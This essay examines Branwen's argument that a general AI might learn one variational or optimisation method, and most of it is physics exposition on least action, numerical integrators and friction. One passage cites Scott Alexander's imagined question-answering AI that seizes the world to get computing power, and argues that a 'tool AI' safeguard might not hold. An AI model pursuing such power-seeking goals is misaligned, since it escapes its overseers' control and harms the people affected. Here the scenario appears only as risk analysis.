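# Would a general intelligence converge on one reasoning method, such as optimisation or variational principles?

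## The claim that general intelligence converges on one method

Convergence on one method is the idea that a learning system, once it is capable enough and has met enough different problems, will solve most of them with a single procedure instead of a separate rule for each. Writers on AI usually mean optimisation, which is finding the option that makes a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. Examples from physics and engineering make the idea attractive. Physicists can restate many laws of nature, including those for light and for planets, by saying that some quantity is stationary or as small as possible. Engineers with very different problems, such as shaping a bridge or scheduling aircraft, often write down a quantity to optimise and use the same kind of software to do it. If one method works on so many problems for people, a machine that learns from examples might find it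 too.

### The lifeguard's problem

A lifeguard at the water's edge sees a swimmer in trouble 40 metres out from the shore and 60 metres along the beach. The lifeguard runs at 4 metres a second and swims at 1. Swimming straight to the swimmer is the shortest route, at 72 metres, and takes 72 seconds. Running to the point on the beach directly opposite the swimmer and then swimming straight out takes 15 + 40 = 55 seconds. In *Nautilus*, Aatish Bhatia quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that the shortest path "has too much water in it" and the path with the least swimming "has too much land in it".

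The best route lies in between. Let y be the distance, in metres, between the opposite point and the place where the lifeguard enters the water. The total time in seconds is

T(y) = (60 − y)/4 + √(40² + y²)

where the first term is the running and the second the swimming. At the best entry point a tiny shift either way neither gains nor loses time, so the slope of T is zero there:

−1/4 + y/√(40² + y²) = 0

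This gives y = 10.3 metres and a time of 53.7 seconds. Pennings (2003), in *Do Dogs Know Calculus?*, solved the general case. For running speed r, swimming speed s and a target x metres offshore, y = x/√((r/s)² − 1). As long as the beach is longer than y, its length does not affect the result.

The time T is the objective, the quantity to be made as large or as small as possible. Optimisation means finding the allowed option with the best value of the objective. Calculus is one way to do this, but a lifeguard who tried every metre of the beach with a stopwatch would also be optimising.

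Near the best entry point, small changes in position barely affect the time. Going in one metre too early or too late adds about a hundredth of a second, whereas a one-metre shift at the point directly opposite the swimmer changes the time by almost a quarter of a second. T is stationary at y = 10.3, which means that small changes in y leave T unchanged to first order. Both the lowest and highest points of a curve are stationary.

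One number fixes the whole route here, because the quickest way across uniform sand or uniform water is a straight line. If the lifeguard instead starts well back from the sea, on sand that gradually gets softer, the quickest route may bend along the way, and the lifeguard has to choose among whole curves. The time a curve takes is the sum, over short pieces of it, of each piece's length divided by the speed there. In symbols, T[path] = ∫ ds/v. Travel time and length are both functionals, which are rules that assign one number to a whole path or function.

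Drew Baden's optics notes for the University of Maryland (2017) introduce refraction with a lifeguard example, then apply the same calculation to a ray of light that changes speed as it passes from one material into another. Setting the slope of the travel time to zero gives Snell's law of refraction, sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂, where each v is a speed and each θ is the angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface. The claim that light takes a path of stationary travel time is a variational principle, a statement that a system's actual behaviour makes some functional stationary.

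A lifeguard or a computer optimises by comparing options. A variational principle only describes what happens, so it can be true of a ray of light even though the ray does not compare routes. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how easily a learning system whose behaviour fits such a description would start comparing options itself.

### Branwen's argument

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) was a response to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May of that year. Branwen, an independent writer, argued that simple neural networks acquire general abilities when trained on enough varied data with enough computing power. The argument about variational principles is in a later appendix, "It From Byte", which dates from about March 2023, when Branwen's newsletter, *March 2023 News* (2023), linked to it.

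The appendix starts with the safety question of whether a model trained without human data would lack agency, meaning that it wouldn't choose actions for their expected outcomes. Language models learn to imitate people who plan and pursue goals, because human text is full of such people. Branwen thinks that even a model trained only on, say, the flow of rivers and the motions of the solar system is not guaranteed to lack agency. People already find it useful to predict natural systems by treating them as if they had aims, a habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, and it might help a network predict them for the same reasons.

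Part of the appendix answers Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Branwen had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus found this unnatural and compared it to thinking of physics as an agent that cares only about evolving the universe according to the laws of physics. Janus wrote that the agent is at best "an epicycle", one of the extra circles astronomers once added to keep Earth-centred models working. Branwen accepted the comparison to physics, but argued that treating physics as an agent is more like putting the Sun at the centre, which feels wrong but gives a simpler and more powerful description.

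The reasons for saying so come in a short passage headed "Variational Interpretations". Set out as premises, they run roughly like this:

1. Many systems can be described as minimising or maximising one overall quantity. Branwen's cases are a river running downhill, a planet in orbit, light crossing water, and evolution.
2. That description gives the same predictions as a step-by-step simulation and is usually much cheaper to work out.
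3. Training pushes neural networks towards whatever predicts well, costs little and applies widely.
4. So a network trained on enough different systems will learn one reusable procedure, needing only the system and the quantity to be filled in each time, and will not build a separate bag of tricks for each.

The conclusion is more guarded than the passage's tone suggests. Branwen grants that the variational route can take more resources than a direct one, so a network modelling only Pluto's orbit would probably never learn it. Branwen also treats how many systems would be "enough" as an empirical question.

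The examples differ most on premise 1. For light, the functional is travel time, and the calculation recovers a known law exactly. For the river, Branwen imagines predicting its course from a map by supposing that the river wants to minimise its height. This often works because water at each spot runs down the local slope, but a rule about the local slope does not rank whole courses against one another. A stream that reaches a hollow will fill it and make a pond, even if far lower ground lies just over the next ridge. A reply from October 2025, *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*, goes further and denies that fluid flow in general has a variational principle. Branwen calls the trick universal, but concedes in the same appendix that random computer programs "simply run" without minimising or maximising anything.

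The answer bears on AI risk because much of the worry about advanced AI is about agents. Scott Alexander, on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, imagines a question-answering machine that tries to take over the world to get more computing power for its answers. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes an account of one proposed safeguard, a "tool AI" that works out the best action by some measure and reports it to a person. If a model could learn the procedure for pursuing goals from data about rivers and planets, neither that safeguard nor the removal of human data would be dependable. In that case, improving the one shared procedure might also raise the model's ability in many fields at once.

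### Existence, discovery and reliance

Three claims that people often conflate lie between premise 1 and premise 4. *Existence* is the claim that there is a shared method, one procedure that a system can apply to many kinds of problem by changing only the problem's description. *Discovery* is the claim that training would lead a network to this method. *Reliance* is the claim that a capable system would then use it instead of heuristics, which are special-purpose rules that work on a limited class of cases and are not guaranteed to work outside it.

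Whether a single method exists depends heavily on how broadly "method" is defined. Calling any process that ends in a good answer "optimisation" makes the claim trivially true and uninformative about how a machine would think. The claim has real content if optimisation means finding the stationary path of a known functional, but how many problems fit that definition is an open question. Someone also has to describe the problem before the method can be applied. Pennings derived a formula for a dog fetching a ball in a few lines of calculus, but only after assuming a sharp shoreline, a ball that stays put, constant speeds and a dog that starts swimming the moment it enters the water.

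Training may not find a general method even when one exists. Addition handles every sum, but a network trained on a modest number of sums may not learn to add. Branwen estimates that a network could probably memorise tens of thousands of worked examples in the space that the general procedure would occupy. Branwen expects training to favour the procedure as the number of examples increases, because a table of memorised answers grows with each example and the procedure does not. This is plausible for addition, but extending it to variational reasoning requires a further assumption, that the network can find both the general procedure and the right quantity for each system through small adjustments that each improve its predictions a little.

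A system can also have the general method without relying on it. A student who has derived Snell's law from the principle of least time does not minimise travel time for each new ray, because the law gives the angle in one line. A network could likewise answer familiar cases with special rules that take little computation, and use the general method only for unfamiliar cases, if at all.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it relies on optimisation, because close to a stationary point a crude rule does almost as well as an exact calculation. Pennings unintentionally showed this with a Welsh corgi named Elvis. He threw a ball into Lake Michigan, ran after the dog, and stuck a screwdriver in the sand where Elvis entered the water. Elvis ran at 6.40 metres a second and swam at 0.910, so the quickest route has y = 0.144x, where x is the ball's distance from shore and y is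 the distance from the entry point to the point on shore nearest the ball. Over 35 throws the entry points fell near that line, though Pennings judged the agreement by eye, without a statistical test, and left out the couple of occasions when Elvis jumped straight in. Elvis entered the water a little early on 23 of the 35 throws, but this barely slowed him down. With a ball 12 metres out, entering 2.1 metres from the nearest point instead of 1.7 adds about six thousandths of a second.

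A dog could find the quickest route to a ball in the water by following a crude rule. Science News' *Calculating Dogs* describes a proposal by Pierre Perruchet and Jorge Gallego, who worked with a Labrador named Salsa at a lakeside beach near Nîmes. They suggest that the dog never considers the whole route, but at each moment compares how fast it is closing on the ball by running with how fast it would close by swimming straight at it, and jumps in when the two speeds match. If the ball is a distance x from the shore and y further along it, a dog running along the shore at speed r closes at r·y/√(x² + y²), which falls to zero as the dog draws level with the ball. A dog swimming at speed s closes at s. Setting the two closing speeds equal gives the equation for the least total time, so the rule picks the same entry point as a comparison of entire routes.

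Pennings replied with a throw for which the two accounts predict different routes. According to Science News, he stood in the water 10 to 12 feet from shore, with Elvis beside him, and threw a stick parallel to the beach. Elvis swam to land, ran along the sand and dived back in. A dog that always took the fastest approach available at that moment would have swum directly for the stick. The moment-to-moment rule therefore can't fully explain what Elvis does, although it might if he had one extra habit, such as making for land whenever the stick goes far. The same problem arises with a network whose predictions agree with a variational principle, because a good set of special rules would also agree with the principle on ordinary cases. Finding out whether the network uses the principle or such rules takes either a case on which they differ or an examination of the computation inside the network.

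## How variational principles work in physics

The lifeguard had to choose only one number, the place to enter the water. In mechanics the unknown is a whole motion, with a position for every moment, and the quantity that physicists make stationary is the action. The action S adds up a function L, the Lagrangian, over the time that the motion takes:

S = ∫ L dt, where L = kinetic energy − potential energy

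The principle of stationary action compares motions that share the same starting place and time and the same ending place and time. The real motion is one that makes the action, S, stationary.

### A thrown ball

Suppose someone throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, a ball at height x moving at speed v has L = ½v² − 10x. One simple family of trial motions is x = a·t(2 − t), where t is the time in seconds. Every member leaves the hand at t = 0 and returns at t = 2, and a is its greatest height in metres. The velocity is 2a(1 − t), so the action is

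S(a) = ∫₀² [2a²(1 − t)² − 10a·t(2 − t)] dt = 4a²/3 − 40a/3

A trial path that peaks at 4 or 6 metres has an action of −32. The path that peaks at 5 metres has an action of −33.3, the lowest of all the trial paths. Newton's law gives the same motion, because the acceleration along a trial path with a peak height of a metres is −2a, which equals the gravitational acceleration of −10 only when a = 5.

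Feynman explains the principle in *A special lecture*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Potential energy enters the action with a minus sign, so time spent high up lowers it. But getting up there and back in 2 seconds takes speed, and kinetic energy raises the action. Above 5 metres, the extra kinetic energy raises the action more than the extra height lowers it.

### From the action to Newton's law

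Those trial motions were all parabolas. Ruling out every other shape requires varying the whole curve, and the steps are the same for any Lagrangian.

Let x(t) be the real motion, and add a small departure η(t). Every trial motion has to start and finish at the same places, so η is zero at both ends. The velocity changes by dη/dt, and to first order the action changes by

δS = ∫ [(∂L/∂x)·η + (∂L/∂v)·(dη/dt)] dt

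The departure and its slope are not independent, so the next step is to get rid of the slope. Integration by parts does this, and leaves a term that depends only on the two ends:

δS = [(∂L/∂v)·η] at the ends + ∫ [∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂v)]·η dt

The end term vanishes because η is zero there. The remaining integral has to be zero for every possible η, including one that is zero except for a brief blip around a single moment. That can only happen if the bracket is zero at that moment. Since the blip could come at any time, the bracket is zero throughout:

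d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For a mass m with potential energy V(x), L is ½mv² − V(x). The left side is then mass times acceleration and the right side is the force, −dV/dx, so the equation is Newton's second law.

For the thrown ball, a departure η of any size changes the action by exactly ½∫(dη/dt)² dt. This is never negative, so the 5-metre parabola has a lower action than every other curve with the same ends.

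To treat a different system, a physicist changes only the Lagrangian, L, and repeats the same steps. For two bodies that attract each other, L contains both kinetic energies and the shared potential energy, and varying each path in turn gives an equation for each body. For a pendulum, the physicist can write L in terms of an angle, without working out the tension in the string.

The hard part is finding L. Kinetic minus potential energy is the wrong L for particles near the speed of light, and forces such as friction do not come from a potential energy. *A special lecture* describes the search for the right action as trial and error, in which physicists rearrange equations they already know until the equations fit the form. Feynman calls this the same problem as finding the laws of motion. Plugging in the system and the quantity, as Branwen instructs, is therefore possible only after most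 of the scientific work is done.

### Stationary is not always least

Physicists often call this the principle of *least* action, but the derivation used only the condition that δS is zero. In *When action is not least*, Gray and Taylor (2007) worked out when the action is also a minimum. It is a minimum for any short enough stretch of motion. Over longer stretches it is usually a saddle point, so some small changes to the path raise the action and others lower it. It is never a true maximum, because adding fast wiggles to a path always raises the kinetic energy. Lagrange mistakenly claimed that it could be, as did Gray and Taylor in earlier papers.

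One comparison is with routes on a globe. An arc of a great circle is the shortest route between two points as long as it covers less than half the circle. An arc that continues past the point opposite its start is still straight, in that it never turns left or right, but pulling the route far enough to one side makes it shorter.

A mass on a spring shows the same thing in numbers. Take L = ½v² − ½x², for which one full swing lasts 2π, or about 6.3 seconds. A departure η changes the action by exactly ½∫[(dη/dt)² − η²] dt. Over a motion lasting T seconds, a single hump of height c, η = c·sin(πt/T), changes it by

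c²(π² − T²)/(4T)

A departure from the true path with a single hump of height c raises the action if the motion lasts less than half a swing. If the motion lasts 6 seconds, that departure lowers the action by 1.09c², while one of the same height with one hump up and one down raises it by 0.14c².

A computer program searching for the 6-second motion with the least action would never finish, because making the single hump taller always lowers the action further. To find the real motion, the program would have to solve for the path where the first-order change in the action is zero. A variational principle is therefore not always an optimisation problem. This counts against reading the principle as a goal, since no 6-second path has the least action.

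### How quantum mechanics explains the principle

In classical mechanics, the principle does not require foresight, although it can seem that a ball needs information about where it will land before it can follow the path of least action there. The Euler–Lagrange equation describes the same motion using only conditions at each instant. *A special lecture* argues that if a whole path has the least action, every short piece of it must have the least action between its own ends, or else changing that piece would lower the action of the whole path. Over a very short piece, only the local slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope determines the force. A ball that responds to the force at each instant will therefore trace the stationary path.

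Quantum mechanics explains why the action has this role. Feynman worked out the explanation in his 1942 doctoral thesis, first published in Feynman (2005) with a paper by Paul Dirac on the Lagrangian in quantum mechanics. To find the probability that a particle goes from one point to another, a physicist assigns a complex number to every conceivable path between them. These numbers all have the same size, but each has an angle, or phase, of S/ħ, where S is the path's action and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The physicist adds the numbers for all the paths and squares the size of the total.

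For most paths, a slight change in shape alters S by many times ħ, so neighbouring paths have unrelated phases and their contributions cancel. Near a path of stationary action, S barely changes from one path to the next, so the contributions have nearly the same phase and add up. For the thrown ball, a parabola that differs in height from the real one by δ metres has an action larger by 4δ²/3. The phases agree to within one radian only if δ is below about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. The ball appears to follow a single path because the contributions from paths outside this narrow band cancel.

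The calculation only adds up contributions from different paths, although Feynman writes playfully of a particle that "smells" the neighbouring ones. It also explains diffraction, which the classical principle leaves out. When an obstacle blocks some of the neighbouring paths, the remaining contributions no longer fully cancel, and light spreads out. The sum over paths is one of several equivalent versions of quantum mechanics. Schrödinger's version is an equation for how the quantum state changes from one moment to the next, so quantum mechanics also has a step-by-step description that makes the same predictions.

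### The record across physics

Physicists have found variational statements for much of fundamental physics. In the table, "stationary" and "minimum" are not interchangeable.

| Field | Statement | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Light's travel time between two points is stationary | The laws of reflection and refraction |
| Mechanics | The action, with L = kinetic − potential energy, is stationary | Newton's second law, for forces that come from a potential |
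| Electromagnetism | The integral of ½ε₀E² − B²/2μ₀ − ρφ + J·A over space and time is stationary when the potentials φ and A vary | Maxwell's equations relating the fields E and B to charge ρ and current J |
| General relativity | The total curvature of a region of spacetime, plus a term for matter, is stationary | Einstein's field equations |
| Quantum ground states | The average energy is a minimum over all allowed wavefunctions | The lowest energy level and its wavefunction |
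| Density functional theory | The energy, as a functional of electron density, is a minimum | The ground-state energy and density of an atom, molecule or solid |

In optics, the principle led to a risky prediction. Fermat argued in 1657 that nature acts by the shortest time. This explains the bending of light seen in experiments only if light travels more slowly in water than in air, which nobody could then measure. A teaching note from QuarkNet (2025), a programme for physics teachers, credits Fizeau and Foucault with confirming the theory two centuries later by measuring the speed of light in air and other substances.

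General relativity has a variational principle for the motion of a falling body as well as one for spacetime itself. Fienga and Minazzoli (2023) explain in *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* that a body in free fall follows the path that maximises its proper time, the time shown by a clock travelling with it. As with the action, this holds for short enough stretches. For slow bodies in weak gravity, maximising proper time amounts to minimising the ordinary action. A clock inside the thrown ball would gain about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds on one in the thrower's hand, more than it would on any other path between the same two events.

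Many variational principles restate laws that physicists first reached another way. Physicists had Newton's and Maxwell's equations before they found the actions that yield them. General relativity is a partial exception, because David Hilbert derived its field equations from an action in 1915, at about the same time as Einstein reached them by a different route.

Density functional theory shows that proving a functional exists can leave the problem of finding it unsolved. A wavefunction for N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so it is impractical to store for all but the smallest molecules. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the ground-state energy is a functional of the electron density alone, which depends on only three coordinates. Their proof does not give the functional, and nobody has found a usable exact form. Chemists therefore use approximations, and the accuracy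 of their results depends on which one they choose.

### Estimating a ground-state energy

The strongest support for Branwen's premise that the variational route is usually easier comes from calculating ground states. The standard technique, the Rayleigh-Ritz method, is to guess a form for the answer with some adjustable numbers, then choose the numbers that make the energy as low as possible.

Consider a particle in a one-dimensional box of length 1. In units that remove the physical constants, a wavefunction ψ(x) has the average energy

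E = ∫(dψ/dx)² dx / ∫ψ² dx

and ψ has to be zero at both walls. The simplest curve that meets this condition is x(1 − x). Its slope is 1 − 2x, so the top integral is 1/3 and the bottom one is 1/30, which gives E = 10. The exact ground state is sin(πx), with energy π² = 9.87, so a one-line guess is only 1.3% too high.

The estimate can never be too low, because any allowed ψ is a mixture of the exact states of the box, and its average energy is a weighted average of their energies. The guess x(1 − x) gives 99.86% of the weight to the true ground state. Adding x²(1 − x)² to the guess, in the amount that minimises the estimate, brings it down to 9.86975, against an exact 9.86960. Someone who did not know the exact answer could still tell that the second estimate was better, because it is lower.

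*A special lecture* uses the same technique to estimate the capacitance of two nested cylinders, and shows how it can go wrong. Feynman first guesses that the electric field between the cylinders is uniform. When the outer radius is twice the inner one, this gives 1.50, in convenient units, where the true value is 1.44. For a thin wire inside a cylinder a hundred times wider, it gives 0.51 where the true value is 0.22. Letting the field vary linearly with radius brings the estimates to 1.444 and 0.346. Minimisation finds the best candidate in the chosen family, so the estimate can still be poor if no candidate is close to the true field.

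### Forecasting from the present

Predicting motion is a different problem, because the action principle takes the end point as given. The calculation for the ball assumed that it would be back in the hand after 2 seconds. Someone who knows only that the ball left the hand at 10 metres a second does not yet know where it will be after 2 seconds, because that is what they are trying to predict.

One way round this is to guess the end point, find the stationary path to it and check whether that path starts at the right speed. If the guess is that the ball will be 4 metres up after 2 seconds, the ball would have to leave the hand at 12 metres a second, which is too fast. A guess of zero gives 10, which is right. But each guess requires solving a whole problem, whereas Newton's law gives the answer directly from the starting speed.

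The end points may also fail to determine a single motion. In an example from Gray and Taylor, a force repels a particle from a fixed point. Depending on the chosen place and time of arrival, two real motions from the same starting place may lead there, or one, or none. A starting position and velocity, by contrast, normally determine a single motion.

In some problems, both ends are known. The lifeguard knows where the swimmer is, and a mission planner knows where Mars will be when a spacecraft arrives. *The Least-Action Principle* develops a method for finding orbits in cosmology from conditions at both ends. Astronomers can observe where galaxies are now but not how fast most of them are moving across the sky, so the method can use conditions in the early universe in place of the missing velocities. These are planning or reconstruction problems, unlike forecasting how a river or a planet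 will move from its present state.

Branwen's examples in *The Scaling Hypothesis* include planets. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre, publishes tables of planetary positions called ephemerides. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, produced theirs by fitting numerically integrated orbits to observations. Numerical integration means computing the forces on every body, moving each one forward by a small time step, and repeating. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650, and DE441 covers roughly thirty thousand years.

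Fienga and Minazzoli describe the same approach at the three main centres that make ephemerides. The models include the Sun, the planets, hundreds of asteroids and corrections from general relativity. Over the period the observations cover, the best ephemerides are accurate to about 1.5 metres in the distance to Mars, compared with 150 kilometres for one from 1913. Astronomers also used to write orbits as long algebraic series, but these had too few terms to match the precision of modern measurements.

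Astronomers still use optimisation in this work. They adjust masses, starting positions and other constants by least squares, which minimises the total squared error between the computed orbits and the observations. Earlier in the process, they often derive the equations of motion from a Lagrangian. Between those two stages, the computer calculates the planets' positions step by step, without minimising anything over whole paths.

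Stepping can take a lot of computing time. *La2010* (2011), a study of the Earth's long-term motion, reports that extending one ephemeris to a million years took about four months of processor time on a workstation. The action principle offers no obvious shortcut, because it would require the planets' positions a million years away as an input.

Reasoning about a whole motion sometimes saves work through conservation laws. Emmy Noether's theorem links symmetries of the action to conserved quantities. For example, if L does not depend explicitly on time, energy stays constant. Setting ½ × 10² equal to 10 × height then gives the ball's 5-metre peak without a simulation. This is probably the best case in mechanics for Branwen's idea of a global shortcut that takes little computation. But energy alone does not determine when the ball reaches the peak, and when several planets pull on one another,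 there are too few conserved quantities to determine their orbits.

### Stepping rules derived from the action

The action can also produce better ways of stepping. West (2004), in *Variational Integrators*, explains how to apply the principle after dividing time into steps of length h. The motion becomes a list of positions x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the action becomes a sum with one term for each neighbouring pair:

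h·[½m((xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/h)² − V(xₖ)]

Each position in the middle of the list appears in only two of these terms. Requiring that small changes to xₖ leave the sum unchanged gives

m(xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₋₁)/h² = −V′(xₖ)

where V′ is the slope of the potential energy. This is Newton's law in steps. It also removes the end-point problem, because two successive positions now determine the next. For the ball, with half-second steps, the rule is to double the current height, subtract the previous one and subtract 2.5. Starting from 0 and 3.75 metres, it gives 5, then 3.75, then 0, which matches the exact motion. (The match is exact because gravity is constant here; in general there is some error at each step.)

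Methods of this type are known as variational integrators, and their main advantage appears over long runs. Ordinary stepping methods can slowly add or remove energy that the real system would conserve. Farr (2008) explains in *Variational Integrators for Almost-Integrable Systems* that variational integrators avoid this because their steps follow the exact motion of a slightly different Lagrangian, which keeps the energy error within limits. West tested this by computing the average kinetic energy of a lattice of masses and springs. At large time steps, a simple variational method did better than a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate per small step but gradually lost energy. At high precision, Runge–Kutta needed less computation than the simple variational method, but a fourth-order variational method did better than both. West also warns that variational methods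 can track energy poorly if the steps are too long, and that conserving energy does not guarantee an accurate trajectory.

Farr applies the idea to planetary systems. In the solar system, the planets' pulls on one another are about a thousandth as strong as the Sun's. One method therefore moves each planet along the orbit it would follow around the Sun alone, and adds a small kick from the other planets before and after. Jack Wisdom and Matthew Holman introduced it in 1991 without using a discrete action, and Farr shows that making a suitable discrete action stationary gives the same algorithm. *Variational Discretizations for Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) finds a similar equivalence for a single body in orbit. JPL computes its ephemerides with a general-purpose Adams method, so even careful astronomers do not always choose a variational integrator.

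The ball's stepping rule is essentially the Verlet method, which is widely used to simulate molecules. *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators* (Marsden and West, 2001) includes it among the established methods that can be derived from a discrete action. A program that runs it stores two positions and computes a force. Every path it produces makes a discrete action stationary, but the program never calculates an action or compares paths. A neural network that learned the same rule from examples of motion would also have the good energy behaviour of a variational method without calculating an action.

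## Physical systems that have no variational principle

The actions in the last section were for forces that come from a potential energy. Friction does not come from one, yet it acts on most moving things people see, including rivers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the variational shortcut a trick "we can use universally", so it matters whether systems with friction have a variational principle. Mathematicians have an exact test for this, but the result depends on how one writes the equation.

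### The Helmholtz conditions

A similar test exists for force fields. A force in the plane with components Fx and Fy has a potential energy only if ∂Fx/∂y = ∂Fy/∂x. The force (−y, x) fails this test because the two derivatives are −1 and 1. It pushes a bead anticlockwise around the origin, so the bead gains energy on every lap, which a potential energy that depends only on position can't account for.

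A law of motion can be written as N(x) = 0, where N depends on the whole motion x and has a value at each time. If N comes from a functional S, its value at time t is the rate at which S changes when x is nudged slightly at time t. The order in which second derivatives are taken does not matter, so a nudge to x at 3 seconds must change N at 5 seconds by exactly as much as the same nudge at 5 seconds changes N at 3 seconds. The Helmholtz conditions express this symmetry. They are named after Hermann von Helmholtz, who posed the problem in 1887. *An alternative form of the Helmholtz criterion in the inverse problem* explains that they are the force-field condition extended to a space with infinitely many dimensions. As with force fields, an equation that meets them comes from a functional, at least locally.

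Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with friction c:

mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0

where each prime is a derivative with respect to time. Divide time into steps of length h, so that the velocity at step 5 is (x₆ − x₄)/2h and the acceleration is (x₆ − 2x₅ + x₄)/h². Raising x₆ by one unit changes the mass term at step 5 by m/h², and raising x₅ changes the mass term at step 6 by the same amount. But raising x₆ changes the friction term at step 5 by +c/2h, while raising x₅ changes the friction term at step 6 by −c/2h. The signs are opposite, so the equation fails unless c is zero.

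Now multiply the equation by exp(ct/m). This factor is never zero, so the solutions stay the same. The mass and friction terms combine, and the equation becomes

d/dt(m·exp(ct/m)·x′) + k·exp(ct/m)·x = 0

which passes the test. It is the Euler–Lagrange equation for

L = exp(ct/m)·(½mx′² − ½kx²)

The damped oscillator has an ordinary action, even though its usual equation, as written, cannot be derived from one. Its Lagrangian L is the difference between kinetic and potential energy, multiplied by a factor that increases with time. For a mass of 1 kilogram and friction of 0.2 kilograms per second, that factor grows about 22,000-fold in 50 seconds. Writing down L also requires knowing the friction in advance.

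Helmholtz originally asked about equations as written. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) credits Hirsch with the version of the question that allows multipliers. A single second-order equation in one coordinate always has a suitable multiplier, at least locally. With several coordinates, the multiplier is a matrix that combines the equations, and it must satisfy conditions that Jesse Douglas worked out. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) extends these conditions to systems with constraints.

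Combining a system's equations can change whether they pass the test for a variational principle, even when the solutions stay the same. For example, x″ − x = 0 and y″ − y = 0 pass together, but replacing the second equation with the sum of the two makes the pair fail. *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) gives another example with two coordinates, which has a simple Lagrangian but fails as written.

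For some systems, such as the pair x″ = x² + y² and y″ = 0, no multiplier gives a variational principle. Douglas's conditions require two entries of the multiplier matrix, g₁₁ and g₁₂, to be constant along each motion and to satisfy g₁₁·y = g₁₂·x throughout. The ratio of x to y changes during almost any motion, so both entries must be zero, and multiplying by such a matrix eliminates the equation for x. A claim that a system has no variational principle is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which variables and which rewritings of the equations it covers.

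### Fluids, gases, friction and collisions

*Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*, the October 2025 reply to Branwen, gives four counterexamples. The most important is the Navier–Stokes equations, which express Newton's law for a viscous fluid, such as water, in terms of the velocity at each point. The reply cites a 1972 textbook by Bruce Finlayson for the claim that no variational principle produces these equations. *A canonical Hamiltonian formulation of the Navier-Stokes problem* (Sanders, DeVoria and colleagues, 2023) agrees that none produces them "in their usual form" and credits the first proof to Millikan.

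Millikan's theorem is narrower than the reply's claim. It covers only steady flow of an incompressible fluid, and only functionals of the velocities and their first spatial derivatives. The terms that cause the failure describe the fluid carrying its own velocity along, and don't involve viscosity. When these terms are negligible, as in slowly flowing honey, a variational principle does exist. The steady flow dissipates less energy than any other incompressible flow with the same velocities at the boundary.

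A fluid with no viscosity also has an action, if the variables are the paths of the fluid's particles instead of the velocity at each place. *Variational Projection of Navier-Stokes* (Taha and Anand, 2025) describes Vladimir Arnold's result that such a fluid follows the straightest route through the space of its possible arrangements. Neither special case applies to rivers, because they have both viscosity and strong carrying terms. The reply is therefore right about Branwen's example.

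The Boltzmann equation describes a dilute gas by the number of molecules at each place with each velocity. It contains a single time derivative, which breaks the symmetry just as the friction term does in the damped oscillator's equation. The collision term acts at one instant, so it can't cancel the asymmetry. This rules out a functional for the equation as written, though not for every possible reformulation. The reply's explanation is irreversibility, since a gas that has spread through a room does not collect in one place again, but the damped oscillator is also irreversible and has a Lagrangian.

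As noted in the reply, physicists usually add friction to Lagrange's equations as a separate force, but the exponential factor can make this unnecessary. Whether an action exists again depends on the choice of variable. Sanders and colleagues note that v′ = −v, the equation for a velocity that decays through friction, has no action. The same motion written in terms of position, x″ + x′ = 0, has the Lagrangian ½·exp(t)·x′².

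The reply goes wrong on hard collisions. It argues that the usual action remains stationary even if a ball bounces off in the wrong direction, because each half of the path is a legitimate free motion. That is true only if the place and time of the bounce are held fixed. Suppose a ball of unit mass starts 1 metre from a wall, hits it s metres along at time τ, and after 2 seconds is again 1 metre from the wall and 2 metres along. Its action is

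S = ½[(s² + 1)/τ + ((2 − s)² + 1)/(2 − τ)]

Making S stationary in s requires the speed along the wall to be the same before and after the bounce. Making it stationary in τ requires the same total speed. The only solution is s = 1 and τ = 1, the mirror-like bounce of a perfectly elastic ball. The reply's milder complaint, that the variational treatment is awkward, is fair because one has to assume the number of bounces before starting. The action also does not determine how much energy a lump of putty loses when it hits.

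### Repairs for friction

Lord Rayleigh's method, from the nineteenth century, keeps the ordinary Lagrangian and adds a second function. For the oscillator this is R = ½cv², half the rate at which friction removes energy, and the equation of motion becomes

d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = −∂R/∂v

The right side is the friction force, −cv. This is easy to use, but the motion no longer makes a functional stationary.

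Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, objects that Rayleigh's function is too limited for forces that are nonlinear or depend on the past. Virga (2014), in *Comment on "Classical Mechanics of Nonconservative Systems"*, answers part of this objection by setting Rayleigh's function R to D/n when friction removes energy at a rate D proportional to the nth power of the speed. For example, drag on a fast-moving object removes energy at a rate αv³, so R is αv³/3 and the force is −αv². A function of the present velocity still can't represent a force that depends on the system's history.

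Lars Onsager's principle, from 1931, suits systems in which friction is so strong that inertia hardly matters. For a bead on a spring in honey, it selects the velocity v that minimises

½cv² + kxv

The second term is the rate at which the spring's energy changes. The minimum is at v = −kx/c, which is the correct velocity. Unlike the action, this quantity always has a minimum. But minimising it gives only the velocity at the present moment, so finding where the bead will be in a minute still requires stepping forward in time.

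Harry Bateman, also in 1931, restored a stationary action by adding an imaginary second oscillator, y:

L = mx′y′ + ½c(xy′ − x′y) − kxy

Varying y gives the damped equation for x, but this variational principle requires y, a second system that does not exist. Varying x gives the equation for y, which has the sign of the friction reversed, so y's oscillations grow as x's die down.

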